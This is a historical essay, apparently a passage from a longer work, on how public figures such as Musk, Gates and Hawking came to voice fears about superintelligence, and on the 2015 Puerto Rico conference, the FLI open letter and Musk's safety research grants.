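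Musk's lawyers had already made some details sound more serious. In the 2017 Vanity Fair article, Thiel told a story about an investor who joked, on leaving a meeting at DeepMind, that he ought to shoot Hassabis to save the human race. In the 2024 complaint, the investor "remarked" that shooting Hassabis would have been the best thing he could do for humanity, with no indication that he was joking. The amended complaint of November 2024 covers Google's purchase of DeepMind and the dinners that followed but doesn't mention the quarrel with Page, which is strange if the quarrel was the reason for OpenAI.

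Still, Musk did not make up Page's role for the trial. In April 2023, ten months before he sued, he told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because he used to stay at Page's house and talk late into the night about AI safety. But he told Isaacson that the friendship ended because he had hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. Over the years, his account shrank from a long series of conversations to a single insult, which is easier for a jury to remember. His emails from the time suggest that his fears were more complicated. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he wrote in late 2018 that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of Demis".

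### What the book may have added

Musk's fear of AI predated *Superintelligence*, since the CNBC interview and both of his AI investments came before the book. When he later explained his fear, he talked about Hassabis and Page and did not credit the book with changing his mind. He had little reason to credit Bostrom in a lawsuit, but he did not do so in 2017 or 2023 either, in the accounts covered here.

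The strongest sign of Bostrom's influence on Musk is the change in Musk's vocabulary. In a brief television interview in June 2014, he referred to films and a comedy sketch. On a conference stage that October, two months after recommending Bostrom, he talked about recursive self-improvement, utility functions and a spam filter that behaves like the paperclip machine. He may have recently read a careful version of the argument, but not necessarily Bostrom's, because Barrat's book makes a similar argument and Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued publicly about self-improvement years earlier. The interview also gave Musk less time to explain himself than the conference did.

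He grew more serious about AI in public over the same months. He joked about it in April, admitted in June that he had no idea what to do about it, and called for regulation in October. The book may have given him the confidence to be blunt, since he could now cite an Oxford philosopher instead of a film. But he had other reasons to speak up. He had lost DeepMind in January, and with it his inside view of the company, so public warnings were one of the few ways he could still influence it. Each round of headlines also brought him more questions about AI.

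Emerj thinks Musk's tweet likely helped Bostrom's book sell as well as it did. It is less clear that Bostrom widened Musk's audience, since Musk was already famous.

Musk's spending on AI also changed. Before August 2014 he had bought shares in AI companies to watch them. In January 2015 he gave money for research into making AI safe, which is much closer to what Bostrom had asked for. By then, however, he also sat on CSER's advisory board with Tegmark, whose institute, FLI, handled the gift.

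## What Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and other public figures said

Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence* in March 2015, seven months after Musk did. He had already said twice that year that he shared Musk's concern. He had known about the supposed danger since at least 2010, but did not think much of it then.

### Gates before 2015

In late 2010 Gates reviewed *The Rational Optimist*, a book about human progress by the science writer Matt Ridley, and mentioned some future problems that Ridley had left out. "Some would put super-intelligent computers on that list," he wrote. His own list included bioterrorism and pandemics, the only threats he could foresee that might kill more than a billion people. In a LessWrong thread, *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates* (2010), readers suggested he might have got the idea from Bostrom, Hawking, Rees, Yudkowsky's posts,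 the *Terminator* films or a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. One thought he could have come up with it himself.

In May 2013, Bill Gates still considered the danger from AI remote. According to Emerj's *(All) Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, when a young audience member on Australian television asked him whether AI would ever surpass the human mind, he replied that machines would need a very long time to match human judgement, that the problem was solvable, and that the world had to avoid climate change first. He said human-level AI would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected it by 2029, so Gates's estimate, taken literally, pointed to the 2090s or later.

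### Two remarks in January 2015

On 21 January 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Gates whether AI threatened society or even human survival. Gates said machines might first replace workers too quickly, which he did not expect to be a dramatic problem within ten years but thought could become one within 20 or 30. Later, "strong AI" might control resources and have goals that conflict with people's. He said both threats deserved study, but he did not want anyone to stop or slow AI research. He put himself "more in the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in Google's. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Bill Gates* found it odd to side with Joy while opposing a slowdown, because Joy's essay had argued for halting research in robotics, nanotechnology and genetics.

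A week later, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reported that he ignored the encryption question. On the threat, he wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and their intelligence to be "strong enough to be a concern" a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

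In 2010 he had not been very concerned himself. His forecast had since changed less than his tone. If machines began to replace workers on a large scale between 2035 and 2045, and "a few decades" meant two or three, the danger would arrive between about 2055 and 2075, a few decades sooner than his answer in Australia implied.

Gates did not mention Bostrom on Reddit or to Levy. His use of the term "super intelligence" on Reddit is not evidence that he had read the book, because the question he was answering used the term. His remarks to Levy are more suggestive. Without prompting, he described machines that gather resources and pursue goals at odds with ours, which are the third and fourth steps of Bostrom's argument. But Omohundro had described such machines in 2008, and Musk had been talking about harmful goals since the previous October.

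The Fiscal Times (2015) linked Gates to Bostrom by reporting that the concerns of Musk's that Gates mentioned were "based in the work" of Bostrom. This was too simple, because Musk's fear predated Bostrom's book, and Gates could agree with Musk without having been influenced by Bostrom.

### The recommendation at Boao

On 29 March 2015, Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, interviewed Gates and Musk together at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is hard. He wanted far more effort to go into making AI safe than into advancing it. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that Gates said he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*.

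Gates then gave a reason of his own, which 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quoted at length. He said evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm that turns experience into knowledge. It runs on the brain, a very slow computer that has little memory, can send data to other brains only through "this funny mouth thing", and starts from nothing in each new person. Programmers have not yet written such an algorithm, he said, but once they do, it will run on hardware with none of these limits, and the machine will be superhuman "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". It could then read everything on the internet. "We've essentially been building the content base for the superintelligence," he said.

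Gates described a different route to a sudden leap from the self-improvement that Bostrom stresses. His scenario requires only a good learning algorithm, fast hardware and a library that people have already filled. Bostrom also covers this possibility, and he calls the ready-made library a "content overhang". Gates may have taken the idea from him, or reasoned it out from what any programmer knows about copying and memory. Gates's scenario depends on there being a single algorithm to discover, so no such leap will come if Hanson is right that intelligence is a large collection of separate skills.

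Gates knew the book well enough to recommend it by the time he spoke at Boao. He could have read it before talking to Levy, or in the nine weeks after the Reddit session, perhaps because Musk had recommended it.

### What Gates did next

Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, reported with delight that Gates had also called the research programme FLI was running with Musk's money "absolutely fantastic". Some LessWrong readers had hoped for more than praise. One was reassured that a man with such resources had noticed the problem, while another warned that AI might be eleventh on his list of threats and he might be too busy with the first ten.

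Neither Gates nor his foundation appears among the known donors to AI safety research in these years, a small group that included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. A remark Gates made on Reddit in March 2016 may help explain why. Asked whether he would pick up $40,000 from the roadside, he said he would, because his foundation could save a life for every $1,000 it spent. At that rate, Musk's $10 million would have saved 10,000 lives. Gates did not give this as his reason, but a donor with such a clear alternative could believe in the danger of superintelligence and still spend the money elsewhere.

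In the same session, a user asked Gates whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* quotes his reply that he had seen no concrete proposal for regulating it. Gates said he shared their view that danger arises "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence". He was worried about powerful people, whereas Hawking had warned mainly of machines that nobody could control. Two months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Gates had come closer to Hawking's concern. According to Emerj's summary, he worried that AI might not share human goals but did not think the matter pressing.

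On 1 June 2016, at the Code Conference in California, Gates recommended Bostrom again, along with *The Master Algorithm* by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Domingos explains how machines learn from data and argues that researchers should look for one algorithm that could derive all knowledge from data, much like the one Gates had imagined at Boao. He does not share Bostrom's fear that computers will become too clever, and thinks they do harm because they are too stupid. The two books disagree about the danger, which suggests that Gates wanted people to understand AI more than he wanted to convert them. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*, he called AI "the holy grail" of computer science, and his wife Melinda said that his book bag had lately held "a lot of AI books".

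Bill Gates gave Bostrom his fullest credit in a 2023 essay on his blog, GatesNotes. According to a LessWrong linkpost, he wrote, "Three books have shaped my own thinking on this subject", and named *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *A Thousand Brains*, by the brain researcher Jeff Hawkins. He did not agree with everything in them, and noted that the three writers did not agree with each other. He also thought recent breakthroughs had not made the risk of losing control of AI any more urgent.

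Gates's "shaped my own thinking" is a stronger claim than "highly recommend", and no comparable statement from Musk is known. The claim fits the dates, because Gates made light of the danger in 2010 and 2013 and took it seriously after Bostrom's book came out. But he wrote it eight years after Boao, and one of the three books was not published until 2021. He also did not say whether Bostrom had started his worry or refined it. He had other sources too, and mentioned in the same essay, from which *The Age of AI Has Begun* gives extracts, that he had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016.

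By 2026, Gates no longer explained his concern through books. He said technology had stunned him three times: when he saw a graphical user interface in 1980, when OpenAI's leaders demonstrated what would become ChatGPT in 2022, and when he looked closely at Anthropic's coding tool in 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, 2026). He also now stressed different dangers. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) named lost jobs, harm by people using AI, and the replacement of human relationships as the three major risks. Of all the famous people who spoke up in 2015, he is the most likely to have changed his mind partly because of Bostrom, but the change is hard to find in his giving.

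### Stephen Hawking

Hawking's first widely read warning was a short article he wrote with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They timed it to the April 2014 release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind becomes a superintelligent machine. The Huffington Post ran the article that month, and The Independent ran it on 1 May. The Independent named only Hawking in its headline, so many readers thought the article gave his opinion alone.

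In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking and three co-authors argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. They cited the mathematician Irving Good, who realised in 1965 that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. The short-term impact of AI, they wrote, depends on who controls it, but the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". If an advanced alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would not just reply that they would leave the lights on. Yet they saw little serious research on these issues outside a few non-profit institutes.

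The scientists named CSER, FLI, MIRI and Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute. Three of the four scientists advised CSER, and Tegmark had just co-founded FLI, so they were drawing attention to organisations they belonged to. The only book they cited to support their argument was *The Second Machine Age*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, which is about jobs and wealth. Like Tallinn and Legg, Hawking had voiced his concern before *Superintelligence* came out.

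Hawking's best-known remark about AI came on 2 December 2014. He was showing the BBC new software that learned from his past writing to predict his next word when the interviewer, Rory Cellan-Jones, asked him about AI. Hawking replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and humans could not compete because biological evolution is so slow. He named no book, and the idea of AI improving itself was already in the article he had signed that spring.

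In 2015 Hawking took questions about AI on Reddit and published his answers that October. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project whose engineer has nothing against ants. In another answer he described instrumental convergence, the fourth step of Bostrom's argument, and credited the idea to Omohundro rather than Bostrom. FLI, Tegmark's institute, has used the anthill comparison on its website in almost the same words, which suggests that it and Hawking were sharing material.

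Hawking did endorse one of the three books, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, when it came out in August 2017. The publisher, Penguin Random House, prints his comment alongside praise from Musk, Tallinn, Rees and Bostrom. Much of Hawking's comment repeated the 2014 article, which Tegmark had co-written and which ended by advising everyone to think about how to gain from AI without coming to harm. He turned this into praise for the book by adding that Tegmark "will help you join" the conversation.

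Hawking is not known to have cited *Superintelligence* or Barrat's book. The Future of Humanity Institute, which would have benefited from his endorsement, opened its page about *Superintelligence* with quotations from Gates, Musk and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. Brundage likewise listed Gates and Musk as the book's champions and did not mention Hawking. Hawking may have read it privately, but press lists that count him among the people it alarmed are misleading. Quartz linked him to the book through an open letter on AI safety that he, Bostrom and Musk all signed in January 2015, and wrongly credited the letter to Musk. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, and signing it did not imply an opinion of any book.

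### Steve Wozniak and Ian Hogarth

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told the Australian Financial Review in March 2015 that computers would take over from humans, "no question". He agreed with Hawking and Musk that the future was "scary and very bad for people", and wondered whether humans would end up as gods, family pets or ants. He had long rejected Kurzweil's predictions but now thought they were coming true. He did not mention Bostrom. By June he was cheerfully telling an audience in Texas that clever machines would look after people as people look after their pets. Because his fear faded within three months, it probably did not change him much, and his remarks are weak evidence that anything other than the headlines influenced him.

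Very few investors or executives left a record of reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One who did is Ian Hogarth, the British co-founder of the concert-listings company Songkick. He wrote in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* that he had finished the book on a flight to America and thought a few friends might be interested. He found the case for an intelligence explosion convincing. He also retold Bostrom's comparison of humans with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, once cars and tractors could do their work.

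The chance of an arms race disturbed Hogarth most. Bostrom discusses a slow method in which machines with safe values build slightly cleverer ones and check each of them before going further. Hogarth saw that the winner of a race was unlikely to be so patient, and called this "terrifying". In 2023 the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. By then he had spent years investing in AI companies and writing about the industry, so the book was at most an early influence. His notes still show more about the book's effect on a reader than any celebrity's tweet, because he described which arguments affected him.

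### The unpersuaded

The New York Times reported in 2018 that Mark Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner in November 2014 with Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and other colleagues, hoping to convince him that his fear of AI was misplaced. Musk argued for worry, and neither side persuaded the other.

The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg became public in July 2017, a few days after Musk had warned American state governors that AI threatened civilisation. Asked about Musk's views during a live video, Zuckerberg called it "pretty irresponsible" to drum up doomsday scenarios, and argued that people who wanted to slow AI down were arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

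No public evidence shows that Zuckerberg had read *Superintelligence*. He did not include it in A Year of Books, the online reading club for which he chose a book every few weeks in 2015. Shortform notes that he chose *The Rational Optimist*, which Gates had criticized for not discussing the worst threats.

Musk's retort does not show that reading would have made a difference, because he later said almost the same thing about Gates. Gates had read and recommended the book that Musk recommended, and had publicly taken Musk's side at Boao. In 2023, after Gates had written about the power of the new language models, Musk recalled their early meetings and said, "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is" (Fortune, 2023).

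Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said in December 2014 that fears about AI were normal but to some degree misguided. In 2016 he pointed out that Hawking and Musk, though brilliant, were not computer scientists. But Russell and Legg, who were also worried about AI, were computer scientists, and Legg worked for a company that Google owned. It is not known whether Schmidt had read Bostrom, but Bostrom presented his argument in a talk at Google in 2014.

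On the day of Gates's Reddit session, the BBC published an interview with Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory. Horvitz said he did not think people would lose control of intelligent machines. He had known the argument for years. He had convened a panel of AI researchers to discuss long-term dangers in 2008 and 2009, and in 2014 he had used his own money to fund a hundred-year study of AI's effects at Stanford.

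Journalists sometimes presented the dispute as celebrities against experts. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* mocked Musk, Gates and Hawking as an "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team" for warning about superintelligence without any sign that it was a tangible threat. Brundage thought such replies missed the point. Bostrom and the people who cited him claimed that making much better machines safe might take decades of research, which is a reason to start early. They did not claim that the machines of 2015 were dangerous.

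### Who cited whom

The main statements look like separate judgments until one lists the people and books that each speaker mentioned.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | People cited | Book named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | Hawking and three others, article | Good and others | *The Second Machine Age* |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking, BBC | None | None |
| 21 January 2015 | Gates, interview with Levy | Musk, Joy | None |
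| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | Musk | None |
| March 2015 | Wozniak, newspaper interview | Hawking, Musk | None |
| 29 March 2015 | Gates, Boao Forum | Musk, Bostrom | *Superintelligence* |
| October 2015 | Hawking, Reddit | Omohundro | None |
| March 2016 | Gates, Reddit | Musk, Hawking | None |
| 1 June 2016 | Gates, Code Conference | Bostrom, Domingos | *Superintelligence*, *The Master Algorithm* |
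| August 2017 | Hawking, comment for the publisher | Tegmark | *Life 3.0* |

Bostrom's book appears twice, both times because of Gates, while Musk's name appears five times. Gates and Wozniak were agreeing with Musk, who got his fear, or at least its sharper form, from Hassabis. Hawking published his warning with Russell and Tegmark, who sat with him on CSER's board, which Musk joined in mid-2014. Musk, Gates, Hawking and Wozniak are therefore closer to two sources than four, and those two were in contact.

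Reporters linked these figures' statements to one another. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* and The Week's *Bill Gates* set Gates's answer on Reddit beside Hawking's warning to the BBC. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) connected Gates's answer to Musk's donation. Interviewers and Reddit users then asked the next famous person whether he agreed with the previous ones, and his answer produced another headline. Gates made his March 2016 statement in reply to such a question. Emerj calls his one short answer of January 2015 the "tipping point" for press attention to his views.

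Zuckerberg, Schmidt and Horvitz faced similar questions and disagreed, so agreement was not automatic. People who cite others can also think for themselves. Wozniak added little to what Hawking and Musk had said, but Gates had forty years' experience of software, made his own argument at Boao and went against what he had written in 2010. In early 2018 he criticized a book he loved, Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, because Pinker was too "quick to dismiss" the threat from AI, Quartz reported.

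## The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million

FLI's research programme was about two months old when Gates praised it in March 2015. Musk had announced his gift for it at a private conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. There, AI researchers from universities and companies met Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who had worried about superintelligence for years. The conference helped make the subject respectable among scientists, but Musk had agreed to give the money before it began.

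### Three days in San Juan

FLI held its first meeting, a brainstorming session for about thirty people, at Tegmark's house on 15 March 2014. The participants agreed that their first big task was to make AI safety a mainstream research subject. According to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a handful of independent thinkers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had done most of the work for a decade, with little effect on AI researchers. Some researchers Tegmark knew shared the concern but hesitated to voice it for fear of looking alarmist. He hoped to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that researchers would stop arguing about how afraid to be and agree on projects they could start at once.

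The organisers were outsiders to AI and had to work to persuade people to come. They chose a beach resort in January, charged nothing and picked the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tallinn paid for the conference, and CSER helped to organise it. Stuart Russell helped Tegmark to recruit a scientific committee from inside the field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind among the committee's eleven members. Tegmark then telephoned many researchers until enough had agreed to come to attract the rest.

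The organisers banned journalists and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. Tegmark attributed this to press coverage of Musk's visit to MIT in October 2014. Musk had talked about space for an hour, but most reporters used only his remark about "summoning the demon", made in answer to a student's question at the end. As a result of the ban, most of what later readers know about the discussions comes from the organisers.

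After a morning of introductory talks, the programme had four main sessions of three hours each, with more than two hours free for the beach every afternoon.

| Session | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday afternoon | AI, jobs and the economy | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Sunday morning | How and when to create human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
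| Sunday afternoon | "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Monday morning | Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, David Vladeck |

Bostrom was the first speaker on Sunday afternoon and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, Legg and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity. One session in four was on Bostrom's subject, and he was not on the scientific committee. Few of the AI researchers present probably thought the danger was close. When the organisers polled them, the median answer was that human-level AI would arrive by 2055, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years.

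Many participants needed no persuading. Of the 79 people named in the group photograph, at least 25 worked for, had founded or advised MIRI, FLI, CSER or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Many of the newcomers were eminent. The participant list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes Thomas Dietterich, the president of the main association of AI researchers; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error; and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who helped to found OpenAI that December, also came. But the three best-known figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, appear in neither the list nor the photograph.

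A Wired reporter thought it "remarkable" that someone as famous as Musk had addressed a conference on AI ethics, a field that had long belonged to "obscure academics". CBN Brasil reposted the article as *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015).

### What the open letter asked for

Participants passed round an open letter during the conference, and almost all signed it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published it on 11 January. The text, on FLI's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories expected AI to affect society increasingly, and thought it might help to end disease and poverty. They recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that people could gain from it "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we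 want them to do".

The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction." It traces its concern to Horvitz's panel of 2008 and 2009 and does not mention Bostrom's book.

A longer paper with almost the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), came with the letter. Russell, Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, and two FLI volunteers had condensed suggestions from around the world into a draft, which the participants revised in San Juan. The paper gives examples of useful research in law, ethics and economics as well as computer science, and is not meant as a complete list.

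The letter's broad wording made it easy to sign. A researcher who thought superintelligence impossible could still want a self-driving car to do what its passengers intended. Tegmark argued that people needed only to think the long-term risk "non-negligible" to support a modest amount of safety research, just as they insure a house without expecting it to burn down.

People did not have to accept Bostrom's argument to sign, and the first signatories disagreed about the main question. They included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking, but also Horvitz and Bengio, who both doubted parts of the argument, and LeCun, who signed two months after Zuckerberg's dinner with Musk.

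CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatures on the day the letter was published. By the time *AI Magazine* printed it at the end of the year, it had nearly 7,000, according to the editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and it later passed 11,000. The magazine printed it as a letter from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), a group of ten that included the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, both AI companies in which Musk had invested, but not Bostrom.

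Newspapers read far more into the letter than it contained. One headline Tegmark collected was "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Sign Open Letter in Hopes of Preventing Robot Uprising". Volunteers in India and Boston worked in shifts to remove joke signatures such as "Terminator" and "HAL 9000". The thousands of genuine signatures are good evidence that researchers were willing to call safety a proper subject of study, but very poor evidence that *Superintelligence* had persuaded them of anything.

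### When Musk decided to give

FLI announced Musk's $10 million donation on 15 January 2015. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes the reason Musk gave in the announcement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". Musk credited the researchers and did not mention a book.

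This cannot be the whole explanation, because Musk had agreed to the gift before anyone signed the letter. Tegmark's account puts the steps in this order:

1. Early August 2014: Musk recommends *Superintelligence* on Twitter, and Tegmark gets in touch with him about FLI.
2. A few weeks later: they speak by telephone. Musk agrees to join FLI's advisory board, to attend the conference and "potentially" to fund a research programme, which FLI would announce there.
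3. 24 October: they meet at MIT to plan further.
4. 27 December: Musk nearly withdraws, then offers $5 million over three years and suggests doubling it.
5. 4 January 2015: Musk tells the conference that he will give a large amount, but not how much.
6. 11 January: FLI publishes the letter, and Musk tweets a link to it.
7. 15 January: FLI announces the gift and its size.

Tegmark had reason to make the story dramatic, since he had secured the money himself and was, by his own description, starstruck. He wrote his account two years later, but he quotes the email in which Musk made the offer, which is better evidence than memory. Musk wrote that email 19 days before he said that he was "today" committing the money.

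On the 27 December call, Musk also told Tegmark, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety programme would give people a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would pay lip service to safety while continuing their work. Tegmark replied that the money would make the subject mainstream and draw more AI researchers into it. Musk may already have known which researchers were coming, but he was paying, in part, to encourage the agreement he praised in January.

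The announcement almost failed too. Fifteen minutes before the Sunday afternoon session, Musk's assistant called to say that Musk might not go through with it. SpaceX was due to launch a rocket in two days and hoped to land part of it on a ship for the first time. Its staff did not want other news about Musk to compete with the launch. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, pointed out that the AI researchers did not want publicity either. Musk therefore made the announcement without giving the sum, and Tegmark asked everyone present to keep the news secret.

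*Superintelligence* played a part in this, because Tegmark says that Musk came to FLI's attention through his tweet about the book. The book could have had this effect without changing Musk's mind. Tegmark would probably have found him quite soon anyway, since Musk joined CSER's advisory board, where Tegmark already sat, at about the same time, and gave his talk at Tegmark's university that October. But a later start might have left no time to arrange a gift before San Juan.

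### Where the money went

FLI opened applications on 22 January. AI researchers could apply, as could people studying AI from the perspective of economics, law, ethics or policy, although CSER (2015) expected most of the money to go to technical work. Despite the unfamiliar subject and short deadline, about 300 teams requested a total of roughly $100 million. A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 of them. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, and the University of Oxford put the total awarded at nearly $7 million in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

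Musk provided only part of the $7 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). He had capped his share of this first round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. That made it nearly impossible to use the full $6 million if any project lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, an adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, and concluded that FLI would have to reject good ones. Around May they promised at least $1 million, and after attending the panel's final meeting in June they settled on $1,186,000.

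Subtracting that from $7 million leaves at most about $5.8 million from Musk in the first round, and more than $4 million of his gift still to allocate. It is unclear how much of the rest he paid. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, called the gift a "pledge" on 22 January, but ten days later wrote in FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* that Musk "has donated" the money, although under his own terms it would arrive over several years. The often-repeated $10 million is therefore the amount he promised.

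The largest grant, $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, went to a joint research centre for Bostrom's institute and CSER. The other 36 projects received about $150,000 each on average. FLI had told finalists that cheaper proposals stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy also found that deep learning, the part of AI advancing fastest, was under-represented among the winners.

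Some of the money went to a circle of people who had worried about superintelligence for years. Bostrom's institute shared the biggest grant, and MIRI's researchers won others. Dewey, who worked for Bostrom, helped run the competition. Open Philanthropy disclosed ties to several applicants, including a shared house and a former job at MIRI, but it judged that the panel had favoured neither the insiders nor mainstream academics. Open Philanthropy was not a neutral observer, though its staff had read the proposals and the panel's written reports.

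### What the winners did

The Oxford and Cambridge centre was the project closest to Bostrom's book. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he said it would study the strategic consequences of AI that surpasses people in most fields, and the policies that might reduce the danger. Oxford announced that the grant would make his institute the largest in the world working on the subject. The university wrote in its press release that this growth "follows" his best-selling book, which Musk and Gates had endorsed. The book did come first, but the grant also followed years of work by Tallinn and others to build the two institutes.

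Three projects, including one led by Russell at Berkeley, addressed the value alignment problem through machines that learn what people want by watching how they behave. The approach is attractive because nobody has to write down a complete list of human values, which Bostrom had argued would be very hard. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues published a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both score points when the person's wishes come true, but only the person knows what those wishes are. The robot therefore does best by learning about them, and the person does best by teaching the robot rather than just doing the task.

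Dietterich proposed to build systems that detect when something is unlike the data they learned from, since a system trained in one setting may behave strangely in another. This could be useful to a hospital or a carmaker with no interest in superintelligence. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, received $136,000 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that choose their own targets. In 2016 she co-wrote a briefing paper on the idea for diplomats discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Katja Grace of MIRI, whose doubts about fast progress Brundage had cited against Bostrom, received funding for AI Impacts, a forecasting project that later surveyed machine-learning researchers about when they expected machines to outperform people.

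Tegmark counted scores of technical papers on AI safety and dozens of workshops in the two years after the conference, and FLI's grants paid for many of them. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi joked that FLI had succeeded in founding a field because the meetings had become boring. These counts don't show whether the research was useful. Open Philanthropy said the biggest risk of its own grant was that the research might contribute nothing useful to AI safety, and it also thought that some of the projects would have found funding elsewhere.

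### Did the conference change anyone's mind?

For its best-known participants, probably not. Musk, Hassabis, Legg, Tallinn, Russell and Yudkowsky had all been thinking about the danger well before they arrived.

The conference could change what the other scientists said in public without changing what they believed. If ten researchers all think safety deserves study, but each will say so only after three respected colleagues have, all ten stay silent and each concludes that the others disagree. Once three of them sign a letter at a conference, the other seven can speak up. Tegmark's account fits this. He had known researchers who kept their worries to themselves, and he says many felt comfortable with the subject once they realised how many of their peers were interested in it.

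He is not a neutral judge, and the 300 applications are weaker evidence than they seem, because academics routinely apply for grants and the topics were broad enough for some of them to propose work they might have done anyway. The letter is better evidence, because its first signatories gained nothing by signing and some of them ran the laboratories that were building AI.

A donor who cannot judge whether an intelligence explosion is possible can still notice that the president of the AI association and the founders of DeepMind think safety is worth studying. Musk gave this kind of reason himself. Open Philanthropy had already begun looking into the risk when its staff heard about the conference. They paused the investigation and attended, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a report by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Bostrom's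 book could not have given them the same reassurance, however good its argument, because he was a philosopher and the open question was whether computer scientists would take the argument seriously.

### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held a second, larger conference two years later at Asilomar, in Pacific Grove, California. Geneticists had met there in 1975 to discuss whether their experiments might harm the world, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

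Tegmark lists more than 140 participants, and this time many were powerful. Musk and Larry Page both came, although they had fallen out in 2015. Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg represented DeepMind. Other participants included Eric Schmidt, who had called fears about AI misguided in 2014, Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, and Tom Gruber of Apple. LeCun and Bengio, who had been absent from Puerto Rico, appear in the group photograph. Gates, Zuckerberg and Altman are not on the list.

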